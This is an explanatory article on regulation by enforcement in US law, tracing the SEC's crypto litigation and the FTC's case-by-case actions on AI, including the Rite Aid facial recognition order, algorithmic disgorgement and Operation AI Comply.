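# Regulation by enforcement and its use in AI governance

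## Making policy by rule or by case, and the dispute over crypto

Regulation by enforcement means setting a new standard of conduct for an industry through cases against individual firms, without a prior general rule. The phrase is a term in United States administrative law, usually used as a criticism. Roberta Karmel, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates the sale and trading of stocks, bonds and similar investments, made a version of this criticism in a 1982 book. Cryptocurrency companies took it up in the 2020s. The practice matters for artificial intelligence because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has applied a 1938 ban on unfair and deceptive business practices to AI companies one case at a time.

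Most enforcement applies rules that already exist. If a regulation requires listed companies to publish audited accounts and the SEC fines one that published none, the company could have read the rule beforehand. *Regulation by Enforcement*, by Brummer, Yadav and Zaring, is about lawsuits that introduce legal theories which Congress or an agency could have written down as rules. It distinguishes filling a gap, where an agency works out the details of law that already covers a subject, from filling a "legislative void", where the agency has no such law to build on.

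That border is hard to draw, and some scholars doubt that the complaint about "regulation by enforcement" has much merit. The consumer law scholar Jeff Sovern, in *Is "regulation by enforcement" a pretext for less enforcement?*, reads it as an objection to standards in general. Many statutes require firms to behave fairly or carefully without listing what they forbid, so almost any defendant can say that nobody spelled out the offense. Sovern has a point about the looser uses of the phrase, since Congress often chooses a broad standard on purpose. His reply is weaker where the agency's reading of the standard is new and the firm pays a penalty for conduct that came before it.

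### Rules and cases

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding general rule normally uses notice-and-comment rulemaking. Staff research the problem and draft a rule, which the agency publishes for anyone to comment on. The agency must respond to significant comments. After it revises the draft and its political leaders approve it, the agency publishes the final rule, which binds everyone within its scope from then on. Opponents can ask a court to strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious", the statute's phrase for a decision without adequate reasons. The SEC lost such a case in 2011, when a federal appeals court threw out its rule on shareholder nominations for company boards because the agency had weighed the costs and benefits badly.

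A case starts with something a firm has already done. The agency investigates, then sues in federal court or brings a charge before an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the agency. The two sides exchange evidence and argue, and the judge decides whether the firm broke the law. A firm that loses may face a fine, an order to stop or the suspension of its license. Many firms settle before the judge rules. Formally the result binds only the defendant, but competitors read the complaint and the settlement terms, and a court's interpretation of the law becomes a precedent for the next case.

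Brummer, Yadav and Zaring describe a range of motives for making policy by case rather than by rule. At one end, an agency that does not yet understand a market may be cautious, since deciding one dispute at a time can limit the damage of a mistake. At the other end, the agency wants to escape scrutiny. A lawsuit requires no cost-benefit analysis and no reply to the public, and the agency picks its opponent. People who are not parties can submit written arguments to the judge, called amicus briefs, but neither the judge nor the agency has to respond to them.

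### Why agencies may choose

The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) that an agency can generally choose whether to make policy by rule or by case. Managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred shares while the SEC was considering the company's reorganization. The SEC refused to let them convert those shares into stock of the new company, although no rule forbade the purchases. In 1943 the Court sent the decision back because the SEC's stated grounds did not support it. The SEC reached the same result for different reasons, still without a rule, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. The majority wrote that the choice between a general rule and case-by-case litigation "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". It reasoned that an agency might meet a problem it could not have foreseen, know too little about a problem to fix a rule, or find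 the facts too varied for any rule to cover.

*NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974) confirmed the point for the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections and bargaining. A lower court had told the Board to make a rule before it could treat the purchasing staff at an aerospace plant as employees with a right to unionize. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the Board could announce a new principle while deciding a case. Judge Thomas Ambro pointed out in *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025) that the Board has made virtually all of its law that way.

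In *Bell Aerospace*, the Court acknowledged that making policy case by case could be an abuse of discretion. It noted that the Board was not seeking fines or imposing new liability on people who had relied in good faith on its earlier statements. Lower courts have sometimes applied this exception. In *Ford Motor Co. v. FTC* (1981), a federal appeals court vacated an FTC order because the agency had used a single case to change existing law for a whole industry.

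The constitutional principle of fair notice sets a separate limit, requiring that people be able to know what the law requires before the government punishes them. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two television networks over brief swearing and nudity because the broadcasting regulator had announced its stricter policy only after the programs aired. Agencies can give notice through official guidance as well as rules, and courts accept vaguer warnings in civil cases than in criminal ones. A firm that successfully raises fair notice as a defense in its own case escapes the penalty, but the agency still does not have to make a rule.

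### The FTC's position

Congress has given the FTC unusually strong reasons to prefer cases. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce without listing them. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and the FTC need not prove that the firm meant to mislead anyone. A practice can be unfair without a misleading statement, but the FTC must establish more: that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC worked out both tests in policy statements of the early 1980s, which explain how the agency reads and will enforce the law but do not bind like rules. Congress put the unfairness test into the statute in 1994.

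To turn either test into a general rule, the FTC must follow the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, which, as Congress amended it in 1980 and 1994, adds several steps to ordinary notice and comment:

- The FTC first publishes an advance notice that describes the problem and possible responses, invites comments and sends the notice to its oversight committees in Congress.
- Before it proposes a text, it needs reason to believe that the practice is prevalent. It can rely on its own earlier orders against firms or on other evidence of a widespread pattern.
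- With the proposal it issues a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives.
- It offers an informal hearing, where participants may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts that matter to the rule.
- It publishes a final analysis with the rule, and a reviewing court can strike the rule down if substantial evidence does not support it.

Some of these proceedings have taken many years. The FTC can use the ordinary procedure only where Congress has authorized it, as it did for children's online privacy. Once a Magnuson-Moss rule is finished, the FTC can seek civil penalties from a first offender, which it ordinarily cannot do under Section 5 alone. But a complaint against one firm requires none of the steps above, and a series of complaints can support a later rule by helping to show that a practice is prevalent.

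The FTC's data security cases show how fair notice works under such a broad statute. The FTC sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole customers' payment details. Wyndham argued that the agency had never said what security it expected. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, rejected that argument. It held that Wyndham only needed to be able to foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair under the statute's wording. Privacy law developed in much the same way. Brummer, Yadav and Zaring cite Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, scholars who describe the FTC's settlements as "a common law of privacy" that companies consult when they write their own policies. The agency's AI cases rely on the same statute.

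### Is a token a security?

The crypto dispute tested how far this freedom goes when the technology is new and the old law is detailed. Crypto assets, or tokens, are units recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. If a token is a security, its issuer generally has to register the sale with the SEC and publish disclosures about the business, and a platform that trades it has to register as an exchange.

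Congress never defined "investment contract", the catch-all kind of security, but the Supreme Court did in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), a case about plots in a Florida orange grove. Under the Court's test, an investment contract exists where people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Some tokens clearly meet this test, such as those that carry votes and a share of a project's earnings. Others are harder to classify. Holders of Filecoin can use it to rent storage space on strangers' hard drives, though many people may have bought it hoping that the price would rise. Bitcoin has no company behind it whose efforts could produce the profit.

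The SEC's first crypto cases, in the early 2010s, were against ordinary frauds that involved bitcoin. In July 2017 it published a report on The DAO, an organization that had sold share-like tokens. The SEC concluded that those tokens were securities and warned that others might be, "depending on the particular facts and circumstances". SEC staff published a list of relevant factors in 2019. The agency also began to sue sellers of tokens that had some practical use, on the theory that buyers expected the tokens to gain value. It proposed no general rule on which tokens were securities, and thousands of token sales went ahead without a lawsuit.

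After crypto prices crashed in 2022 and the exchange FTX collapsed in fraud, the SEC turned to trading platforms. By mid-2023 it had brought about 140 crypto-related actions. In one of them, *SEC v. Wahi*, it accused an employee of the exchange Coinbase and two other people of insider trading in nine tokens that it called securities. It did not sue the tokens' issuers or the exchanges. The three defendants therefore had to argue whether the tokens were securities, a question that affected the whole market, and any exchange that listed the tokens had reason to consider dropping them. In June 2023 the SEC sued two large exchanges, Binance and Coinbase, a day apart. The Coinbase complaint identified six tokens as securities that the Binance complaint left out, although Binance also listed them. The Binance complaint identified three that the Coinbase complaint left out, although Coinbase also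 listed them.

The SEC answered that the law had been clear all along. Gary Gensler, its chair from 2021 to January 2025, said in August 2021 that there was "actually a lot of clarity", and its enforcement director denied three times in one speech that the agency was regulating by enforcement. Gensler had been less categorical in May 2021, when he told Congress that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at the SEC and that only Congress could really address the problem.

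Judges largely accepted the SEC's position in cases against companies that had sold their own tokens. The agency won against the messaging company Kik in 2020 and the video-sharing network LBRY in 2022. In July 2023 Judge Jed Rakoff refused to dismiss its case against Terraform Labs, whose dollar-linked token had collapsed the year before. He said the company's fair notice defense relied on "a position that the SEC never adopted".

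In the same month, Judge Analisa Torres of the same New York court held that Ripple Labs had sold its XRP token as an investment contract when it dealt directly with institutions, but not when it sold anonymously through exchanges, where buyers could not know whether their money went to Ripple. Rakoff declined to follow that distinction. In March 2024 the judge hearing the SEC's suit against Coinbase let most of it proceed. Issuers therefore had a weak case that they were surprised by *Howey*, but the district courts had not agreed on how to treat anonymous trading through an exchange, which was Coinbase's business.

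### Coinbase's petition and the Third Circuit

In July 2022, eleven months before the SEC sued it, Coinbase petitioned the agency to write rules on when tokens are securities and how firms that handle them could comply. Much of the petition concerned practical problems with applying existing rules to tokens. Disclosure forms require information about directors and accounts, and a decentralized network may have neither. Brokers must keep "physical possession or control" of customers' securities, and SEC staff generally did not think holding the cryptographic keys to a token qualified. If every transaction had to pass through a registered broker and exchange, nobody could use a token to pay a network's fees.

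After nine months without an answer to its petition, Coinbase asked the Third Circuit to order the SEC to respond. The SEC denied the petition in December 2023, in a single paragraph. It rejected the claim that existing law was unworkable for crypto, and said that it had other priorities and that its current projects might inform any later decision.

On January 13, 2025, a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit rejected Coinbase's main argument, that by suing crypto firms the SEC had made a policy change so large that it had to make rules. Judge Ambro wrote for the panel that Coinbase kept confusing possible grounds for throwing out an enforcement action, such as a new theory that lacks a legal basis or fair notice, with grounds for ordering an agency to write a rule. Coinbase had found no case in which a court ordered a rulemaking for those reasons. The court also rejected the claim that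 tokens had removed a factual premise of the securities laws, that firms can comply with them, because the SEC had never based its rules on every newcomer being able to comply.

Coinbase won on the third point. Courts review a refusal to make rules with great deference, but the agency has to explain its reasoning, and Ambro found the SEC's paragraph "vacuous". The SEC had disagreed with the practical objections in one sentence, which did not show that it had considered them. It had also referred generally to all its other pending rules without explaining why those came first. The SEC's lawyers told the court that years of successful cases proved the law workable, but the court could not consider that reason because the agency had not given it in its order. The reason was doubtful anyway, since most of those wins concerned whether an issuer had sold a security, and they were weak evidence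 that an exchange could register and stay in business.

The court held the refusal arbitrary and capricious and sent it back to the SEC for a fuller explanation, but declined to order a rulemaking. Its model for ordering one was a 2002 case in which the workplace safety agency had delayed a rule on a carcinogen for nearly ten years while workers were at risk. Coinbase's interests, by contrast, were mainly economic. Ambro added that a reasoned statement that the SEC needed more information, or had more urgent work, would probably be enough.

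Judge Stephanos Bibas joined the opinion in full and wrote separately on fair notice. The majority had said that the issue belonged in individual enforcement cases, and that the 2017 report in any event gave notice that some tokens could be securities. Remarks by officials such as Gensler did not count as the agency's position. Bibas wanted more specific notice of which tokens were covered and how a firm that handles them could comply. At oral argument the SEC's lawyer would not say definitively whether Bitcoin was covered. Coinbase screened tokens with a questionnaire based on *Howey*, and the SEC cited it as proof that the company knew the law. Bibas regarded penalties in such cases as criminal in function, because they punish and deter rather than compensate victims. He wrote that courts must bar any penalty that a firm could not reasonably have foreseen. He did not think the SEC necessarily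 had to make a rule to fix the problem, since it "could just state its position on crypto assets unequivocally".

His concurrence is not binding, and he agreed that the question was premature, but it identifies where the SEC was most vulnerable. A company that sold share-like tokens after 2017 had an official report describing its conduct, while an exchange listing a hundred different tokens had much less guidance.

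### From lawsuits to proposed rules

In the SEC's suit against Coinbase, no appeals court decided whether the company had fair notice. Gensler left office a week after the Third Circuit's ruling, and the SEC dropped the suit in February 2025 and its suit against Binance later. Brummer, Yadav and Zaring had warned that a successful suit creates precedent that later officials cannot undo. The Coinbase and Binance suits ended without a final judgment. The old leadership had adopted the policy behind them without asking for public comment, and the new leadership could abandon it the same way.

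The SEC then began to put its views in writing. It set up a Crypto Task Force under Commissioner Hester Peirce in January 2025, issued a formal interpretation of how the definition of a security applies to crypto assets in March 2026, and proposed a set of rules, Regulation Crypto Assets, on August 18, 2026 (Free Writings, *SEC Proposes New Regulation Crypto Assets*, 2026). Paul Atkins, who became chair in April 2025, has himself called the earlier approach "regulation by enforcement" (Reed Smith, *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework, Marking Shift from “Regulation by Enforcement”*).

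The proposal would let a new project raise up to $5 million over four years without full registration, and a larger one up to $75 million a year, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026). It also addresses whether a token can stop being tied to a security, which the lawsuits had left open. An issuer could certify on a form that it had finished or permanently abandoned the work it promised to buyers, and the token would then no longer be subject to an investment contract. These provisions are about raising money, whereas much of Coinbase's petition was about trading and custody.

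None of this had become a binding rule by early December 2026. The SEC must consider the comments on its proposal before adopting a final version. The CLARITY Act, a bill that would have divided oversight of crypto between the SEC and the commodities regulator, failed to advance in the Senate on September 15, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Lost Its Clarity. Here’s How Industry and Government Are Rebuilding* (2026). In December Atkins said staff should start notice-and-comment rulemaking on tokenized securities in the coming months, as CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026) reported. For now crypto firms depend mainly on the March interpretation, which a future commission could withdraw without notice and comment.

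## How one case sets a standard: Rite Aid and orders to delete models

Crypto companies fought the SEC in court, and judges ruled on their arguments in published opinions. Companies that the FTC accuses usually settle, so the agency's record on privacy and AI consists mostly of complaints and settlement terms. Other firms have to work out from those what the law allows.

### From investigation to consent order

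The FTC's case against the dating site OkCupid went through the usual steps. In 2014 OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos, with location and other data, to Clarifai, a facial recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. OkCupid's privacy policy ruled out such sharing. The FTC opened an investigation after a New York Times article in 2019, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). It issued a civil investigative demand, a subpoena the FTC uses to compel documents or testimony before deciding whether to bring a case. To enforce the demand, the FTC had to petition a federal court, which it did in May 2022, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*.

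After an investigation, the commissioners vote on whether to file a complaint. They need only "reason to believe" that the firm is breaking the law or is about to, and that a case would serve the public interest. If the firm has already agreed to terms, the FTC publishes the complaint and a consent order together, as it did with OkCupid in March 2026. A consent order is a settlement that binds one firm, usually without an admission of wrongdoing, and carries penalties if the firm breaks it. In federal court, it has legal force once a judge signs it. OkCupid paid nothing and agreed not to misrepresent how it handles personal data.

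Other firms study these orders, usually with the help of lawyers. In 2026 the FTC settled with Kochava, a data broker, and barred it from selling, without people's consent, data that reveals their visits to places such as clinics and shelters. Although the settlement did not bind other data providers or their customers, Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advised them that it reinforced the need for careful checks on location data.

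The FTC publishes its complaints and orders and bases new ones on old ones. Privacy lawyers treat them much like precedents, and over the years a vague ban on unfairness and deception has become fairly specific. Solove and Hartzog therefore compare this body of complaints and orders to common law, the law that judges build up case by case.

The objection is that hardly any court has tested that content. Unlike a judge's precedent, which follows argument from both sides, a consent order records what one firm would accept to end a case. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the FTC can often get terms in a settlement that it might not get from a court. A settlement also doesn't bind the FTC in its next case. In December 2025 the agency even set aside a final order against the AI writing service Rytr.

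The Kochava case supports both sides. A federal judge refused to dismiss it in February 2024 and accepted that an invasion of privacy can itself be a substantial injury, so the legal theory was partly tested in court. But the settlement was looser than the FTC's 2024 settlement with another broker, X-Mode Social. X-Mode could neither sell sensitive location data nor use it in its own products, whereas the Kochava order restricts only sale and disclosure. Its list of sensitive places also drops union offices and prisons and adds military sites. *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, written by three former federal consumer protection officials for Notice & Comment, criticizes the new order for retreating from earlier "baselines". The FTC could make the change without asking for comment or giving reasons, because the baselines were only settlements.

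### What Rite Aid did

From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. In December 2023 the FTC (2023) filed a complaint and a settlement in federal court. There was no trial, so the facts in the complaint are allegations, though many come from the company's own records.

Rite Aid built a database of "persons of interest", mostly from security camera stills and phone photos. It trained store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the database grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Cameras photographed customers as they came in, and software from an outside vendor compared each face with the database and calculated a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with the vendor, employees received an alert on their phones with both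 pictures and an instruction. The alert generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. For most people in the database, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

The complaint gives no overall error rate, because Rite Aid never tracked one. Between December 2019 and July 2020 its employees left about two thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome. The FTC looked instead for matches that were unlikely to be right:

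- More than 5,000 alerts in that period came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had entered the person in the database.
- More than 2,000 followed or preceded an alert for the same person in a distant place, so close in time that one person could not plausibly have caused both.
- One entry set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores.
- An entry from a store in the Bronx set off over 1,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, more than 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of these, and each time it was "Bad Match".

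The Bronx entry accounted for nearly 5 percent of all alerts in its period, which implies a total of more than 20,000. These figures show that thousands of alerts were probably wrong, but not what share of the total.

Employees acted on false alerts by following customers, searching them, ordering them out and accusing them in front of family or coworkers. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another store they called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". White people were the largest group in the areas around about 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts from stores in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores.

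### Why it was unfair, and what the order required

The FTC based its case on what Rite Aid had failed to do. The company never tested the software's accuracy or asked either of its two vendors for test results, even though the first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". Rite Aid had rules on image quality but often used blurry or badly lit pictures. Employees who received any training mostly learned how to operate the software. Rite Aid also kept entries in the database after they had produced hundreds of false matches.

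The unfairness test requires a substantial injury, and the FTC pointed to wrongful accusations, searches and people turned away from a pharmacy. Customers could hardly avoid the system, since Rite Aid did not tell them about it and told employees not to reveal it. The complaint's account of the injury covers the last part of the test, whether benefits outweighed the harm, in one sentence and does not estimate how much theft the system prevented. A court might have asked for an estimate, and Rite Aid could have argued the point if it had not settled.

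No rule specified how retailers should use facial recognition, and the FTC issued its warning about biometric technology in May 2023, almost three years after Rite Aid had stopped using its system. Even so, the company had little reason to be surprised by the FTC's action, because it had broken its own policies on image quality and on recording outcomes, and it knew that the system produced false alerts. The settlement also imposed no fine.

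According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the order bans Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. For any other automated biometric security system, the company must put safeguards in place and stop using the system if it cannot control the risks. It must tell customers when it enters them in such a system's database or acts against them because of a match, and answer their complaints in writing. It must also delete the photos it collected and any algorithms developed from them. The chief executive must certify compliance every year.

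The case also shows how an old order can expose a firm to new charges. Rite Aid had settled a data security case in 2010 and promised to vet its service providers. The FTC charged that it broke that promise, partly by checking many vendors orally and keeping no records. The new order also requires a security program with outside assessments.

The ban had little effect on Rite Aid, which was in bankruptcy and had stopped using the system years before. The complaint was more useful, because other retailers could turn its criticisms into a checklist: test before use, check error rates by race and gender, control image quality, train staff and record outcomes. But the FTC named no acceptable error rate, so retailers had to guess how accurate a system must be.

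### Orders to delete models

The Rite Aid order requires algorithmic disgorgement, the deletion of models or algorithms built with unlawfully obtained or used data. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the reasoning is that a trained model is a product of its data. A company that deletes only the photos keeps what it gained from them.

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested data from Facebook users. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces how the wording developed. The 2019 order covered "any algorithms or equations" that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The settlement order introduced the term "Affected Work Product" for models developed "in whole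 or in part" with the data, and gave the company ninety days to destroy them.

In 2022 the FTC applied the remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected children's data without their parents' consent. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* reports that in 2023 Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had to delete data products, including algorithms, derived from customers' videos that it had unlawfully reviewed. These cases arose from missing consent or a deceptive statement. Rite Aid's photos came mostly from its own cameras and employees, and the FTC objected mainly to how carelessly the company used them. The Rite Aid order also goes further than the earlier ones by requiring the company to direct third parties to delete the images and whatever they built from them.

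The FTC's current leadership is less keen on the remedy. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Neither the OkCupid settlement, published the same day, nor a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required deletion. Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the OkCupid photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the order bound only OkCupid and its parent company.

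### Does deletion work?

Supporters of deleting models argue mainly that it deters violations. Gesser and colleagues note that a complex model can take years and millions of dollars to build, so losing it is a serious penalty. A first violation of Section 5 ordinarily brings no fine, so a company can expect to gain from taking the data if the worst outcome is having to delete some files after the product has shipped. In *Position*, a paper mainly about copyright, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) compare such a penalty to a rule that a thief need only return what he is caught with. They add that deleting the source files does not remove the head start a company gained by training on them.

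This argument is strong for a small model that owes most of its value to the data in question, such as a face matcher trained on one app's photos. It is weaker where the bad data contributed little. Under the "in whole or in part" wording, a single unlawful file could require the deletion of a model trained almost entirely on lawful data. Ordinary disgorgement covers only the profits that come from the wrong, a principle for which Utsunomiya and colleagues themselves cite a 1940 Supreme Court case, *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures*. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, traced the agency's authority to order deletion to its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", as Mintz quotes her. Everalbum, WW, Ring and Rite Aid all settled, so no judge had to decide whether deletion met that standard.

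Copies are a different problem, because a company may have licensed its model or used it to build others. The Next Web found no way to know whether anything derived from Clarifai's models survives elsewhere. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, warn about synthetic data, artificial examples that developers generate to resemble real ones. A firm could train an image generator on photos it had no right to use, produce millions of artificial faces and train a new model on those. The new model would never have processed a real customer's photo, and an investigator would have trouble tracing it back to one.

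Verification is also hard. An outsider cannot see that a file is gone from every server, and the FTC relies largely on the company's own certification. Executives have a reason to be honest because a false statement to the agency is risky, but they may not know about every copy. Utsunomiya and colleagues propose that developers keep verifiable records of the data behind each update to a model and save frequent checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages of training. If a source turns out to be unlawful, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before the model was trained on it and retrains from there without it. Because an auditor can check this process, Utsunomiya and colleagues prefer it to unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model.

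If a developer trained a large general-purpose language model on text from across the web and had collected a small part of that text unlawfully, the Everalbum wording, read literally, would cover the whole model, later versions built on it and perhaps smaller models trained on its answers. Thousands of businesses might depend on these models. Going back to an earlier checkpoint would save money only if the unlawfully collected text was added late in training. If the developer had mixed it in from the start, the last checkpoint without it would be almost untrained.

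The orders against Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid posed no such difficulty, and they are a poor guide to what the FTC could win in court against a frontier developer. A narrower order would be easier to defend. It could require the developer to delete the data, keep it out of the next training run and retire the current model by a fixed date. But the developer could still profit from the violation until that date, which model deletion was supposed to prevent.

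### Limits set by the courts

Courts have cut back the FTC's remedies several times when companies refused to settle. The agency had ordered a medical laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" data security program after a file with patients' details leaked through file-sharing software. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, threw out the order. The court assumed that the poor security was unfair, but held that the order was unenforceable because it did not tell the company which specific acts to do or stop. An order to delete a particular model by a given date is clearly specific enough to pass that test, but an order to keep an AI system "reasonably" safe might not be unless the FTC spelled out the safeguards.

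For decades the FTC went straight to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act and won both injunctions and refunds for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this section allows only injunctions. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) describes the slower route to refunds that remained in most cases. The FTC must first win a final cease-and-desist order in its own administrative court, then sue in federal court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

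Courts then restricted the in-house stage too. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not seek civil penalties for securities fraud before its own administrative law judge, because the claim closely resembled common law fraud and belonged in a federal court with a jury. On March 20, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, extended that reasoning to the FTC. The case concerned Intuit's advertisements for "free" TurboTax software, which most taxpayers could not use for free. The FTC had first sued in federal court, failed to get a preliminary injunction and moved the case in-house. An administrative law judge ruled against Intuit, and so did the commissioners, who imposed a twenty-year order covering anything the company advertised as free.

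In *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), Judge Edith Jones wrote for a unanimous panel that a deceptive advertising claim has the same core as the old legal actions for fraud and deceit. Congress had made such claims easier to win by no longer requiring proof of intent or damage, but it could not take them away from the courts. The panel vacated the FTC's order and held that the case must proceed in federal court, where the agency may have to meet a higher standard of proof.

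The ruling covers only deceptive advertising. The panel expressly left open whether the FTC can try other unfair or deceptive practices in-house, so the ruling would not clearly apply to a case like Rite Aid's, which the FTC brought in federal court anyway. Consent orders also look safe, because Jones distinguished earlier Supreme Court decisions by noting that the parties had agreed to the proceeding. But the FTC Act lets a company appeal an in-house order in any circuit where it does business, so a national firm can choose the Fifth Circuit, as Intuit, a California company, did.

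*AMG* had left the FTC a route to refunds for deceptive advertising, but the ruling also blocks the first step of that route. A company accused of exaggerating what its AI product can do now has less reason to pay in a settlement, unless the FTC can show that the company broke an existing rule. In that case, the agency can seek refunds directly in federal court.

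## What the FTC pursues: from false AI claims to frontier developers

Most of the FTC's AI cases concern advertising, so the *Intuit* ruling affects them directly. Since 2024 the agency has used Section 5 against more kinds of AI business and abandoned one of its own theories, without writing any general rule on AI.

### False claims about AI products

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. Three were against Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, which sold online stores. The companies told customers that AI would help the stores make money, and charged some of them tens of thousands of dollars. The FTC estimated customers' losses at $25 million or more for Ascend and over $15.9 million for FBA Machine. Federal courts temporarily halted all three businesses. The schemes were familiar ones with AI added to the sales pitch, and the FTC already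 had a rule on selling business opportunities that let it seek refunds directly in federal court.

The fourth case was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". It told consumers they could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and that it employed no lawyers. The company agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the service, and not to claim without evidence that it could replace any professional service. All five commissioners, from both parties, voted for the case. The standard was not new, since advertisers have long needed evidence for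 claims about what a product can do.

The fifth company was Rytr, whose case went beyond advertising and later fell apart.

The campaign continued after the administration changed in January 2025 (Meuti, *One Year In, FTC's Operation AI Comply Continues Under New Administration*). That year the FTC acted against Workado, which sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing. Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy, but according to the FTC, the tool was only 53 percent accurate in tests on general text. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) attributes the gap to the model's training. Workado said it had developed the tool on a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but it had trained the underlying model mainly to classify academic writing.

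Air AI sold conversational AI and business opportunities to entrepreneurs and small firms. The FTC accused it of making false promises about earnings and refunds, and the proposed settlement included an $18 million judgment. Customers may get back less than the amount of a judgment. In the FBA Machine settlement, for example, the FTC agreed to suspend part of a $15.7 million judgment because the defendants could not pay.

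Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms sold a service called "Active Listening". They told advertisers that it used AI to pick up conversations near people's phones and other devices and choose ads to match. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The final orders came on August 26, 2026 and last 20 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*. The three firms must pay $930,000 in total, which will go to Cox's customers.

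The firms had also claimed that consumers opted in to the listening by accepting their apps' terms of service. The FTC said that clicking through mandatory terms is not consent to such an invasive service, and that collecting the voice data would itself have been illegal if the product had worked as advertised. Companies that do listen to conversations now know the agency's view of consent, although none was in the case to argue against it.

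### Rytr and tools that others can misuse

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant whose listed uses included "Testimonial & Review". The tool could turn a few words of input into a detailed product review, with specifics the user had never supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced hundreds of reviews and others tens of thousands. It argued that Rytr gave others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, and that a service likely to flood the market with fake reviews was unfair in itself. It did not accuse Rytr of lying to its own customers. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any service dedicated to writing reviews.

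The vote was 3–2. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, objected to treating a generative AI tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud". He became chair of the FTC in January 2025. That July, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders and the investigations begun under the previous administration, and to seek changes to any order that would "unduly burden AI innovation".

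On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order. According to DiResta's summary, the agency concluded that its complaint had not described a violation. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know its users would break the law.

The last of these reasons is debatable, since a company that sees one account generate tens of thousands of reviews has some grounds for suspicion. But the original case was weak too. In announcing it, the FTC described reviews "potentially containing false information" and did not identify any shopper who had been misled by one. A judge might have settled how much a toolmaker must know, but Rytr did not want to litigate and the FTC reversed itself. A later commission could return to the 2024 theory just as easily.

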